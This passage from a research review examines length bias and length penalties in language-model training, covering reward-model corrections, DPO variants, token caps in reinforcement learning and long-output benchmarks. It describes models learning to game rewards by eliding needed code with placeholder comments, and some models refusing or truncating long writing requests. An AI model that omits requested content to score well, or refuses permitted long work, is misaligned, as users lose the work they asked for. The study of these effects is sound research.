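Bu and colleagues compared both with length balancing, which corrects the data by discarding comparisons until, for every size of length gap, the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. They used each reward model to train Vicuna-7B on WebGPT questions and had GPT-4o compare the resulting answers with those produced using the uncorrected reward model. They reported separate results for prompts they classed as length-sensitive, based on the lengths of the answers that raters had chosen and rejected.

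| Reward model | Average answer, tokens | Wins–losses against uncorrected | Wins–losses on length-sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | 198 | 16%–50% | 12%–52% |
| Uncorrected | 261 | – | – |
| Length balancing | 125 | 25%–45% | 20%–56% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28%–31% | 26%–40% |
| Weight set by the prompt | 228 | 37%–28% | 40%–30% |

Length balancing overcorrected, producing answers less than half as long as the uncorrected model's and more than a third shorter than those from before any RLHF. These answers lost most heavily on prompts where length had mattered to the original raters, as one would expect if the model had dropped things people wanted. But GPT-4o only picked the better answer, so the short ones may have lost because of missing content, thin explanations or simply their length.

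The same correction worked better on the technical questions in Singhal and colleagues' Stack data. It again made answers shorter than they were before RLHF, cutting them from 203 tokens to 148, yet the simulated raters preferred them to the standard model's answers 57% of the time. Answers can evidently be shortened this much without the raters judging them worse.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate extra pairs of answers designed to separate the quality of the content from verbosity, and train the reward model on them. In principle, this could teach the model to ignore the padded file's commentary and still give the elided file a lower score for its gap. But Lamparth and colleagues point out that one of the main tests of the method used only pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer. Such a test can't show whether the reward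 model has come to favor short answers too much.

### Corrections without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. DPO treats the model's own probabilities as a reward. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model now gives to an answer $y$ and $\pi_0(y)$ the probability it gave before training, the implied reward is

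$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift. Training raises $r$ for the preferred answer $y_w$ relative to the rejected answer $y_l$. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so a long answer has more terms with which to build up a large total.

The length-regularised version assumes that the developer wants to maximise the raters' reward minus $\alpha$ per token. Working through the algebra gives the probability that training tries to match to the raters' choices, with $n_w$ and $n_l$ for the two lengths and $\sigma$ now standing for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

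$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) + \alpha(n_w - n_l)\big).$$

When the preferred answer is the longer one, the last term accounts for part of the preference, so the model has less to learn from the pair. If a rater prefers the complete file to the elided one and $\alpha$ is 0.001, the 600-token gap contributes 0.6, which makes the first update towards the complete file about 29% weaker. If the rater prefers the elided file, the first update towards that file is about 29% stronger. If the three files' scores reflect how often raters choose each one, training favours the elided file once $\alpha$ passes 0.00167, the same threshold as for the ordinary penalty.

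Length-normalised methods such as SimPO divide by length. The implied reward is the average per token,

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{n}\log \pi(y),$$

and SimPO asks for the preferred answer to lead by a fixed margin. This takes away the advantage of having more terms in the sum but puts no price on each token, so it has no built-in reason to favour the elided file.

Park and colleagues tested the length-regularised version on a summarisation task in 2024. According to Lamparth and colleagues, both penalty strengths lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45% at one setting of $\beta$. Park's group called the drop statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. A shorter summary could lose because it omits a point or because the judge favours longer summaries, and the win rate doesn't distinguish the two.

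Developers also correct for length when they evaluate finished models. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model judges a model's answers against those of a baseline. Its length-controlled version fits a statistical model of the judge's choices, roughly

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\big(\text{quality gap} + \phi\, f(\Delta n) + \text{effect of the prompt}\big),$$

where $\Delta n$ is the difference in length. It then sets the length term to zero and reports the win rate that remains. This trains nothing, but developers choose between models by such scores. A model that loses because it left out half an answer also wrote less, so the adjustment may forgive some of the loss as the judge's taste for length.

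### Group Relative Reward Rescaling

A newer method multiplies the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, presented it at the ICML conference under the name Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³. For an answer of $n$ tokens, in a group of answers to the same prompt that average $\bar n$ tokens, the reward is

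$$R' = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, n/\bar n}.$$

Hard tasks show most clearly why the reward is multiplied by a length factor. Suppose eight attempts all fail and score 0. If a length penalty is subtracted, the shortest failure gets the highest reward, so training pushes the model toward shorter failures. If the scores are multiplied by a length factor, they all stay at 0 and the model learns nothing about length from them. Li and colleagues found that subtracted penalties shortened answers quickly and reduced task performance at every strength they tried, while the multiplied version kept improving. Because $\bar n$ comes from the model's own attempts, the length used for comparison is longer for prompts that need long answers. Some penalties on reasoning length provide part of this protection by applying only to correct answers.

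In chat training, GR³ kept answers from growing longer with no visible loss in performance. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 77.2 on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with answers averaging 1,171 tokens. Ordinary GRPO raised the score to 90.6 but doubled the average length to 2,343 tokens. GR³ raised the score to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens.

GR³ keeps short failed answers from winning, but it can still favor a short, incomplete answer that earns partial credit. The three files average 800 tokens. At an $\alpha$ of 0.33, the value Li and colleagues settled on, the padded file gets 5.55, the complete file 5.83 and the elided file 6.23. The elided file wins whenever $\alpha$ is above about 0.21. Li and colleagues choose $\alpha$ by checking that an answer of average length with the top score would still beat the group's average, and this group passes that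 check. If the grader ran the file and gave the elided version 0, that version would lose at any $\alpha$.

The result also depends on how the scores are scaled, because the ratios between scores matter when they are multiplied. In chat training, Li and colleagues first convert each score to a number between 0 and 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. With the complete file as the reference, the three scores become 0.57, 0.50 and 0.27, and the elided file comes last. The method alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model will learn to elide.

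### Whether any correction removed content

None of these experiments checked whether the answers contained everything the prompt asked for. Singhal and colleagues measured length, reward and simulated preference. Bu and colleagues measured length and GPT-4o's preference, Lamparth and colleagues measured accuracy, confidence and flattery, and Li and colleagues used benchmark scores. A later refactoring experiment with a small model counted missing code.

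Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models and similar training, most of which dealt with length. In five of these works, answer quality fell in at least one setting, including two where the reviewers' own retests showed the drop. They conclude that none of the 30 reported enough to rule out that the correction had moved the problem elsewhere. But they looked mainly for shifts towards confidence or flattery and did not check whether answers had lost content.

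One experiment came close to showing that pressure for brevity makes models leave out needed content. In 2023, Wu and colleagues trained a model with three reward models, one each for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. When they gave relevance more weight, answers became shorter and the completeness score fell, so pressure to cut irrelevant text also removed relevant text. But the training included no length penalty, accuracy fell as well, and the completeness score came from a reward model used in the training rather than an independent check.

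The best evidence that a correction can leave the content intact comes from Li and colleagues' programming tasks, where tests run the code and usually fail if a piece is missing. On LiveCodeBench, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.6 when trained with GR³ and 42.4 when trained with ordinary GRPO, and the GR³ version used about a third fewer tokens per answer (7,504 compared with 10,956). Most of those tokens were presumably reasoning, and the programs are short, so the result doesn't show how the same training would affect a request for a 900-token file that no test will run.

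## Short training examples as a limit on long answers

A developer can limit how much a model writes without penalising length. In supervised fine-tuning, every example answer ends with a stop token. If all the examples are short, the model learns when to stop only from short answers, so it gets no training in continuing a long one.

Let $h(t)$ be the probability that the model stops after word $t$, given that it has got that far. The chance of an answer longer than $T$ words is

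$$P(\text{length} > T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1 - h(t)\big).$$

Fine-tuning pushes a model's chance of stopping at any given word towards the share of training examples that stop there, out of those that run at least that long. Suppose that share is 1 in 400 at every word, so that the examples average 400 words. A model that matched this share would have about an 8% chance of writing more than 1,000 words and a 1 in 22,000 chance of writing more than 4,000.

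A real model also takes the request into account, so it can learn to keep going when a user asks for 1,000 words. But it may have no examples to learn from for a 10,000-word request. Zhang and colleagues, whose LIFEBENCH tests asked for texts of set lengths, measured the probability of the stop token in a few open models while changing only the requested length. Longer requests generally made the stop token less likely up to 2,048 words. At the longest lengths, the pattern often reversed, as expected if the models had learned to adjust only within a familiar range.

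### The LongWriter experiment

*LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported the first controlled test of this explanation. The researchers first measured how much four commercial and four open models would write. Using eight instructions, four in English and four in Chinese, they asked for texts such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire, at six lengths from 1,000 to 30,000 words. No model wrote more than about 2,000 words, even though the researchers had set the output cap as high as it would go and checked that it hadn't cut any answers off.

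They then fine-tuned one pretrained model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of a set of 180,000 chat examples. Each version left out all answers above a certain length.

| Longest answer allowed in training | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The second and third versions differ by only about 3,400 examples, all between 1,000 and 2,000 words long, yet the ceiling on answer length doubled. Adding so few examples hardly changes the average length of the training answers, so the ceiling must depend mainly on the longest answers.

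Removing long answers also removes the requests that called for them, so this experiment can't separate the effect of training on long texts from the effect of training on requests for them. A later comparison suggests that long texts alone are not enough. Bai and colleagues added 6,000 long examples to the general data in two ways. One set paired user requests with long answers written by GPT-4o. The other paired long texts from pretraining data with instructions that a model wrote to fit them. The researchers scored output length from 0 to 100, where 100 is exactly the requested length and 0 is less than a third of it or more than four times as much.

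| Long examples added | Length score, requests for 2,000–4,000 words | Length score, requests for 4,000–20,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 0 |
| Existing texts with invented instructions | 18.1 | 0 |
| User requests with written answers | 76.0 | 80.3 |

The existing texts, which were 2,000 to 32,000 words long, didn't help at all. Bai and colleagues blame messy web text and instructions unlike those of real users. If they are right, fine-tuning has to teach the model which kind of request calls for a long answer, and the length of the examples matters only insofar as it helps teach this.

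GPT-4o couldn't write the long answers in one go either. The researchers had it plan each text and then write one paragraph of 200 to 1,000 words at a time, with everything written so far in the prompt. This increased the length of GPT-4o's output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. Models fine-tuned on these texts could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words in a single answer. The training set contained fewer than 100 examples of 20,000 words or more, which probably explains the upper limit.

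The way training examples are weighted can also work against long answers. If every example counts equally, a token in a 10,000-token answer has a hundredth of the influence of a token in a 100-token answer. Bai and colleagues found that this gave worse results on tasks that need long answers, so they weighted every token equally instead.

Training on long examples may make a model worse at meeting shorter length requests. Bai and colleagues report no general bias towards longer answers, but Zhang and colleagues found mixed results when they compared the model trained from GLM-4-9B with the ordinary chat version. When asked for 8,192 words, the trained model had an average length error of 35%, compared with 87% for the chat version. When asked for 1,024 words, its error was 66%, compared with 16% for the chat version.

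A length limit learned from short training examples probably doesn't explain GPT-4 Turbo's placeholder code. On 120 writing tasks, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a length score of 81.2 for requests of 500 to 2,000 words, but only 12.3 for requests of 2,000 to 4,000. Its output cap leaves room for about 3,000 words, so the cap can't account for most of that drop. The placeholders, however, appeared in answers that should have fitted well below 2,000 words. Training examples could explain them only if the examples themselves contained abbreviated code, which Bai and colleagues did not test because they varied only length.

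Reinforcement learning can also teach models to write longer answers without long training examples. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, started from a pretrained model and had another model estimate a suitable range of lengths for each request. An answer below the range received a length score equal to its length divided by the lower end of the range. For a 3,000-word essay with a range of 2,700 to 3,300 words, a 900-word answer would score 0.33, and each extra word up to 2,700 would raise the score slightly. This is the reverse of a length penalty and encourages padding, so a separate part of the reward penalised repetition. The length reward rose steadily during training. The final model had extra pretraining on books, reports and papers, but the reward also rose in a version without it.

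### How models respond to very long requests

LIFEBENCH covers more kinds of writing than Bai and colleagues' first test. It has 360 base tasks in English and Chinese, divided among answering questions, summarising, reasoning and creative writing. Each task appears at ten lengths and with three wordings ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), which makes 10,800 requests. If $d$ is the difference from the requested length as a fraction of that length, the score for "equal to" is

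$$100\,e^{5d} \text{ if the answer is too short,} \qquad 100\,e^{-2d} \text{ if it is too long.}$$

The score drops steeply for short answers, to 61 for one that is 10% short and 8 for one that is half the requested length. When asked for exactly 8,192 words, none of the 26 models averaged above 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 39.4, while GPT-4o scored 1.6 and missed the target by 86% on average. Even with the more forgiving "at least 8,192 words", 18 of the 26 models scored below 40.

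Zhang and colleagues also asked models for at least 32,768 words, or for roughly the maximum their output caps allowed if that was lower. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, met the target even in the longest tenth of their answers. Most of the others stopped far below their caps, so the caps were not the main cause of the short answers.

Refusals explain part of the shortfall. When asked for 4,096 words, most models refused in under 5% of answers, including refusals that came with a partial attempt. At 8,192 words, the rate approached 50% for OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini. o3-mini mostly refused outright, while o1-mini mostly said the text was too long for one reply and then wrote part of it. The Llama models refused least. Since the average across all models was only somewhat above 10%, most of the short answers must have come without a refusal of either kind.

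Some of these refusals were reasonable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet objected that 8,192 words was far too long for a sensible summary of a government briefing and wrote a shorter one. The keyword search counted this as a lazy strategy.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem starts in pretraining, and they suspect that the pretraining data contains too few long texts. They asked four pretrained models for 8,192 words before any fine-tuning, and the models' average answer lengths ranged from 567 to 1,090 words. Some answers also contained refusals, including partial attempts in 18% of GLM-4-9B's answers.

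This weakens the claim that fine-tuning creates the ceiling, but there are two reasons to doubt that pretraining is the only cause. First, the researchers used example exchanges in the prompt to get the pretrained models to act as assistants, and if those examples were short, the models may have copied their length. Second, GLM-4-9B, which averaged 567 words here, is the same pretrained model that Bai and colleagues got to write more than 10,000. Pretraining may leave a model with a tendency to stop early, but a few thousand suitable examples can evidently change that.

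### Whether the models could have written more

A ceiling of around 2,000 words can't explain why GPT-4o wrote only 326 words when Ma and Liu asked for 1,000. Larger tests didn't find this shortfall at similar lengths. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4o a length score of 91.4 for requests of 500 to 2,000 words, on a scale where 326 words out of 1,000 would score 0. In LIFEBENCH, it missed a 1,024-word target by 12% on average. The 326-word answer looks unusual, and Ma and Liu's three prompts are too few to show why.

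On Ma and Liu's other two prompts, GPT-4o left out two of five topics in quantum mechanics and listed five of the eight challenges requested. These omissions resemble truncated work more than a low word count does. But Ma and Liu report coverage only for the plain answers, so their results don't show whether asking for exhaustive detail restored the missing parts. The temperature also changed, so the results can't isolate the instruction's effect.

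Ma and Liu suggest that human feedback taught the model to be brief, either because raters marked down long-winded answers or because developers overcorrected for verbosity. They didn't test this hypothesis, and the first explanation is hard to reconcile with the evidence that raters usually prefer longer answers.

GPT-4o wrote 988 words when told to be exhaustive, so its shorter answer reflected a learned default rather than a lack of ability. The longer answer doesn't show which stage of training produced that default.

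In LIFEBENCH, o3-mini missed the target by 66% on average when told to write exactly 8,192 words, mostly by writing too little. When told to write at least 8,192 words, it fell only 12% short. A direct refusal falls nearly 100% short, so at most about an eighth of the answers to the "at least" requests can have been direct refusals. o3-mini could evidently write texts of that length, and it refused many of the "exactly" requests because of their wording. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these refusals are a side effect of OpenAI's safety training, but they have no direct evidence.

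Outlines helped other models. Zhang and colleagues wrote an outline resembling a table of contents for each creative task, and the models refined it before writing. GPT-4o mini's length score at 8,192 words was 71.9 with outlines and 1.7 without them, while DeepSeek-V3's was 76.4 with them and 6.1 without. The scores without outlines are averages over all tasks, not only the creative ones, but this difference is unlikely to explain gains this large.

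He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, intervened more directly by preventing the model from stopping early. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for 100 sections totalling about 20,000 words, and it wrote 445 words on average. They then set the probability of the stop token to zero until the last section and blocked closing phrases such as "I hope these". Once a section reached its target length, they also raised the probability of the next section's heading. Without retraining, the model wrote 15,651 words. A model judge rated its stories as highly as the much shorter ones, and its code passed when the researchers ran it.

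Both methods gave the model a structure as well as more room, so an early stop may partly come from losing track of a long task. He and colleagues saw plain models write the first few sections and then skip to the last one. In two models they examined more closely, such failures coincided with changes in the model's attention to the instructions, though they treat this as a correlation. A learned habit of stopping early wouldn't obviously explain the missing middle, since the model still writes an ending.

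### How far newer models get

The leading models of 2025 had passed the 2,000-word ceiling. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-5 averaged 9,050 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 8,929, Gemini 2.5 Pro 5,584, Grok 4 2,765 and GPT-4o 1,241. The model from *LongWriter-Zero* overshot, averaging 13,393 words. The stories from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also usable. An automatic checker found an average of 0.09 contradictions per story for GPT-5 and 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

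Models write much more in total when a request is split into parts. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) describes essays that OpenAI's models wrote in 20 parts, with a target of 200,000 tokens. GPT-5's essays averaged about 313,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 words, which is only about a third of the target. GPT-4o mini's averaged about 28,000 characters.

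These results don't show what changed in training. Companies could have added long examples, as Bai and colleagues did, or rewarded length, as Wu and colleagues did. Output caps have also grown. *Lost in Context* (2026) gives a limit of 64,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, enough for about 48,000 words.

Writing too much has become a common problem among models from 2026. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, cut plans off at 3,000 words, and ten of the 16 models it lists exceeded that limit at least once. Claude Opus 5 averaged 3,654 words and exceeded it in 27 of 30 plans. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,333 words and never exceeded it.

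## Token caps during reinforcement learning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and reinforcement learning tends to make that text longer. Developers therefore set a maximum number of tokens for each rollout in training. A rollout that reaches the maximum before giving an answer usually scores zero, however good its reasoning was. Developers use the cap mainly to save computing time, but it also acts as a steep length penalty.

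### Why developers cap rollouts

The compute needed for reinforcement learning grows with the number of tokens the model generates. In *Just Enough Thinking* (2025), 100 training steps for models with 1.5 billion parameters took 64 hours with a window of about 16,000 tokens and 34 hours with about 8,000, on four machines with eight GPUs each. Long rollouts also fill memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has written. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shorten After You're Right* that long rollouts can make large-scale training impractical.

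A cap also limits the damage from runaway reasoning. According to *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, excessively long rollouts often contain gibberish and repeated words. If the system waits for every rollout to finish before the next step, a few long ones can delay the whole batch.

### What a cap does to the training signal

Suppose the cap is 4,000 tokens and the model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem. With unlimited room, 12 attempts would reach the right answer, but only four of those finish in time. Under GRPO, training goes as follows:

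1. The software stops every attempt at 4,000 tokens.
2. The grader looks for a final answer. The four attempts that finished correctly score 1. The eight that ran out of room score 0, as do the four that were wrong anyway.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score, 0.25, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. The four successes get 1.73 and the other twelve get −0.58.
4. Training makes the tokens in the four successes more likely and the tokens in the other twelve less likely, including the good reasoning in the eight unfinished attempts.

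The model therefore shifts towards lines of reasoning that finish early. If all 16 attempts hit the cap, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

### DLER

Earlier attempts to shorten reasoning with a cap often reduced accuracy. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia argue that the training algorithm was at fault, not the cap. They took two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. They trained them further on 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving a reward of zero to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. They attribute the lost accuracy to three problems.

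The first problem is that tightening the cap from 16,000 to 4,000 tokens made the training signal noisier, raising its average variance from 0.29 to 0.40. GRPO then biased the updates by dividing by each small group's own standard deviation. DLER still subtracts the group's average but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Accuracy kept falling as answers got shorter under GRPO, but with this change it began to recover after about 100 steps.

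The model's attempts also became too alike, which researchers call entropy collapse. The algorithm limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. This limit affected only about 1% of tokens, but they included "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning. DLER raises the limit so the model keeps exploring.

Finally, many problems gave no useful signal. At the start, nearly half of them scored zero on all 16 attempts, mostly because every attempt ran over the cap. Later, nearly 40% scored 1 on all 16, and these were mostly easy problems with short answers. Without a filter for these problems, the model settled at about 2,000 tokens, half of what the cap allowed. DLER discards both kinds of problem and draws replacements. With this filter, answers shortened quickly and then lengthened again towards the cap.

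Across five mathematics benchmarks, the smaller model's average output fell 77%, from 10,499 tokens to 2,466, and the larger model's fell 69%, from 7,747 to 2,405. Both models scored higher than before on all five benchmarks, in tests that allowed up to 32,000 tokens.

The comparison is with the models before any reinforcement learning, though, and such models usually improve with more training under any length rule. A gain from the training could therefore hide a loss from the cap. When Liu and colleagues applied DLER with a 6,000-token cap to a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, its score on AIME, a US high-school competition, dropped from 66.4 to 63.5. They attribute the drop to the quality of the public training data, and they recovered the loss by merging part of the update back into the original model. Li and colleagues, who developed GR³, retested the 7-billion-parameter DLER model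 on four benchmarks. It scored higher than its starting model on two and lower on the two hardest, with 49.5 against 52.4 and 35.6 against 39.4.

### Tighter, softer and conditional limits

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, tightened the cap in stages. With $L$ for the current cap, the rule is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens contain a correct final answer,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

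The token limit $L$ was lowered from 4,000 to 3,000 and then to 2,000, and was included in the prompt during training. The smaller of the two DeepSeek models fell from 10,355 tokens per answer to 3,574, while its average accuracy rose from 56.8% to 57.4%. QwQ-32B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, fell from 8,763 tokens to 4,494 and lost about three points of accuracy. This fits the suspicion that gains from training hid some of the accuracy the weaker models lost to the limit.

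*DAPO* replaces the sudden drop at the cap with a slope. A correct answer scores $S = 1$ and a wrong one $S = -1$, and for an answer of $n$ tokens the reward is

$$R = S - \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } n \le 16{,}384, \\ \dfrac{n - 16{,}384}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384 < n \le 20{,}480. \end{cases}$$

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the range where the penalty increases, gets a reward of 0.5. When the researchers added this penalty to their system, its AIME score rose from 38 to 41. But in experiments on a number puzzle, *VL Norm* (2025) found that the same kind of penalty produced the shortest answers of the methods compared and held back performance.

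A budget can also apply to the average answer, which lets hard problems take more room than easy ones. In the method of Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, an answer within the budget $B$ costs nothing, and a longer one gets

$$R = S - \lambda\left(\frac{n}{B} - 1\right).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the average answer length in a batch exceeds the budget and falls when it doesn't, reaching zero if the model stays within the budget for long enough. An upper limit on $\lambda$ keeps a long correct answer from scoring below a short wrong one. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer length fell from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, and its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. Training ran 19% faster than ordinary GRPO and used 22% less GPU memory. When the researchers also rewarded answers for being under the budget, outputs collapsed to almost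 nothing early in training.

Yuan and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they applied a length reward from the start, so they restricted theirs to correct answers. If $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest correct answers to a prompt, a correct answer gets

$$R = S + 0.5 - \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}},$$

but only if it is longer than $n_{\min}$ by more than a set tolerance. Other correct answers get $S + 0.5$, and wrong answers get no length term. The whole term switches off whenever accuracy falls too far below its best level so far. On logic puzzles, the average length during training dropped by 40%, from 1,477 tokens to 889, and accuracy rose from 79% to 93%.

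### What remains when the cap is gone

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) found in *Budget Internalization* that models trained under a token cap mostly don't return to writing at full length once it is lifted, so the cap still affects users. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a 4,000-token cap and then allowed it 64,000 tokens on AIME problems. It used about 5,000 on average, compared with 27,000 before training. At a 4,000-token limit it beat the original model by 35 percentage points, but at 64,000 it trailed by 30. Two other small models showed the same reversal.

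The researchers repeated the training with an 8,000-token cap and changed how they treated rollouts that hit it.

| Treatment of rollouts that hit the cap | AIME accuracy with 8,000 tokens | AIME accuracy with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Score zero | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Leave out of the update | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Add a graded penalty like DAPO's | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Ask for an answer at the cap and grade that | 7.0% | 77.2% |

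Only the last treatment preserved nearly all of the model's ability to use extra tokens, but it lost the gain at 8,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, the graded penalty hurt performance the most.

When the researchers removed the trained model's answer, added "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times, its AIME accuracy at 64,000 tokens didn't improve, so it had lost more than the habit of continuing. Training on short examples didn't by itself cause this loss. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens raised accuracy at 64,000 tokens to 83.0%, while fine-tuning on reasoning that the researchers had cut off at about the same length lowered it to 40.4%. Bai and colleagues did find a ceiling after training on short examples, but their examples came from a general chat dataset, so they probably changed the model's habits more than its own answers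 would have.

These results are hard to reconcile with DLER's, since Liu and colleagues also tested well above the cap and saw no loss. One likely reason is that Qwen3.5-4B benefits much more from long reasoning than the older DeepSeek models did. Another is that Zavidnyi and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time, so they never tried DLER's three remedies together.

### Reasoning that is too short

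Some shortening is harmless or even useful. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained models with several length penalties at different strengths. In many cases accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. One model scored 24.7% on AIME at about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% at over 12,000. So many studies may report large reductions in length with no loss of accuracy because they start from models that write more than the best length. At lengths below the peak, the model's answers varied more between attempts, and even its most common answer was less often right.

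The cap itself can push a model below its best performance. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for controlling robots, compared caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The 4,000-token cap substantially harmed complex reasoning, and the developers chose 16,000.

A limit at the time of use can do more harm, because the model has not been trained to work within it. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens four models needed for mathematics problems, then allowed them only a fraction of that. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 17% right with half its usual tokens, but 53% when told to answer without any reasoning. Grok 4.1 still scored 80–90% with 30% of its usual tokens, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

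Su and colleagues suggest that unfinished reasoning misleads the model. A simpler possibility is that many outputs were cut off before the model gave an answer. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that asking untrained Qwen3.5-4B for an answer when it reached a 4,000-token limit raised its accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 56 points. The unfinished reasoning was evidently enough for the model to answer many of those questions correctly.

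### Shorter reasoning and shorter deliverables

A user who asks for a file mostly cares about the deliverable, the part of the output they asked for, but a token cap usually covers the model's reasoning as well. Under an 8,000-token cap, a model that spends 3,000 tokens on reasoning and 6,000 on the file can fit by reasoning less. If the file alone takes 9,000 tokens, it won't fit however little the model reasons.

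In the second case, the model might also sometimes write an elided file of 1,500 tokens that contains the edited function and a comment in place of the rest. The table excludes reasoning and scales each rule to a threshold of 8,000 tokens. The three softer rules need a hard limit above 9,000 tokens so that the model can finish the complete file.

| Rule | Complete file | Elided file, tests cover only the edited function | Elided file, tests run the whole file |
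|---|---|---|---|
| Zero beyond 8,000 tokens (DLER, ThinkPrune) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DAPO, with the slope from 8,000 to 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| LACONIC, with a budget of 8,000 and $\lambda = 1$ | 0.875 | 1 | 0 |
| Yuan and colleagues, if the elided file passes | 0.5 | 1.5 | – |
| Yuan and colleagues, if the elided file fails | 1.5 | – | 0 |

When the tests cover only the edited function, the elided file scores higher than the complete one under every rule. A softer penalty narrows the gap between their scores, but this may not help much, because GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group. If half the attempts are complete, half are elided and all pass, a gap of 0.125 produces as large an update as a gap of 1.

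When the tests run the whole file, the softer rules favour the complete version over the elided one. Under the hard cap, both versions score zero, so the model learns neither to elide nor to write out a file that long.

Mathematics benchmarks can hardly reveal this effect, because the graded answer is only a few tokens long. *DAPO* even rewrote its problems so that every answer was a whole number. A model can't leave out part of a whole number, so nearly all the savings must come from the reasoning and any explanation around the answer. Hou and colleagues had GPT-4o label the steps in their models' output before and after training, and steps labeled "finalize and present the answer" were among those that became less common. This is to be expected when the grader gives no credit for presentation, although some of those steps may have been repetition.

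Studies that measured code mostly used short programs. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on LiveCodeBench. With the 8,000-token cap, Qwen3.5-4B's average output fell from 38,300 tokens to 8,300 and its accuracy fell by one point. With the 4,000-token cap, accuracy fell by nine points. Nohara and colleagues trained a model on code and found the same peak at a medium length on two sets of short programming tasks. In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used an adjustable penalty similar to LACONIC's and cut reasoning by 60% across mathematics, coding and instruction following, with competitive scores. These results, like GR³'s on LiveCodeBench, suggest that models can reason less and still write short programs that work. None of the studies counted omitted code or included long documents as tasks.

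Training for coding agents can combine length penalties with strict tests. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), an agent is penalized for any turn over 2,048 tokens except the last, but its final patch scores 1 only if it passes every test, including those that check whether existing features still work. An agent that wrote a 9,000-token file in a single turn before the last would be penalized, but it could spread the file over several turns. If it saved tokens by replacing working code with a comment, it would risk failing a test and losing the whole reward.

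A grader can also lead a model to write less without any limit on length. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes training on long-form answers with a reward based only on whether the evidence supported each sentence. In early runs, answers became much shorter within a few steps, because writing less was the safest way to avoid unsupported sentences. The researchers then added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

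Developers can penalise a long deliverable without rewarding omissions if they set the threshold by what the task needs. *Read Before You Use* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, compares the number of words in an answer, $n$, with the number in a reference answer, $G$:

$$R = S - \frac{1}{2}\min\left(1, \frac{\max(0,\, n - 2G)}{2G}\right).$$

The penalty applies only to answers more than twice as long as the reference. If the reference were the complete 9,000-token file, the model could write out every line without a penalty and would gain nothing by leaving lines out.

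## A length penalty that made a small model leave out code

In a short project in February and March 2026, two researchers tested whether a length penalty can make a small model leave out code. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems in fewer tokens. When they asked the trained model to refactor code, it often left out whole methods that it only had to copy.

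The training contained no programming tasks. If the penalty caused the omissions, the model must have carried a habit over from mathematics to code.

### A penalty on correct answers only

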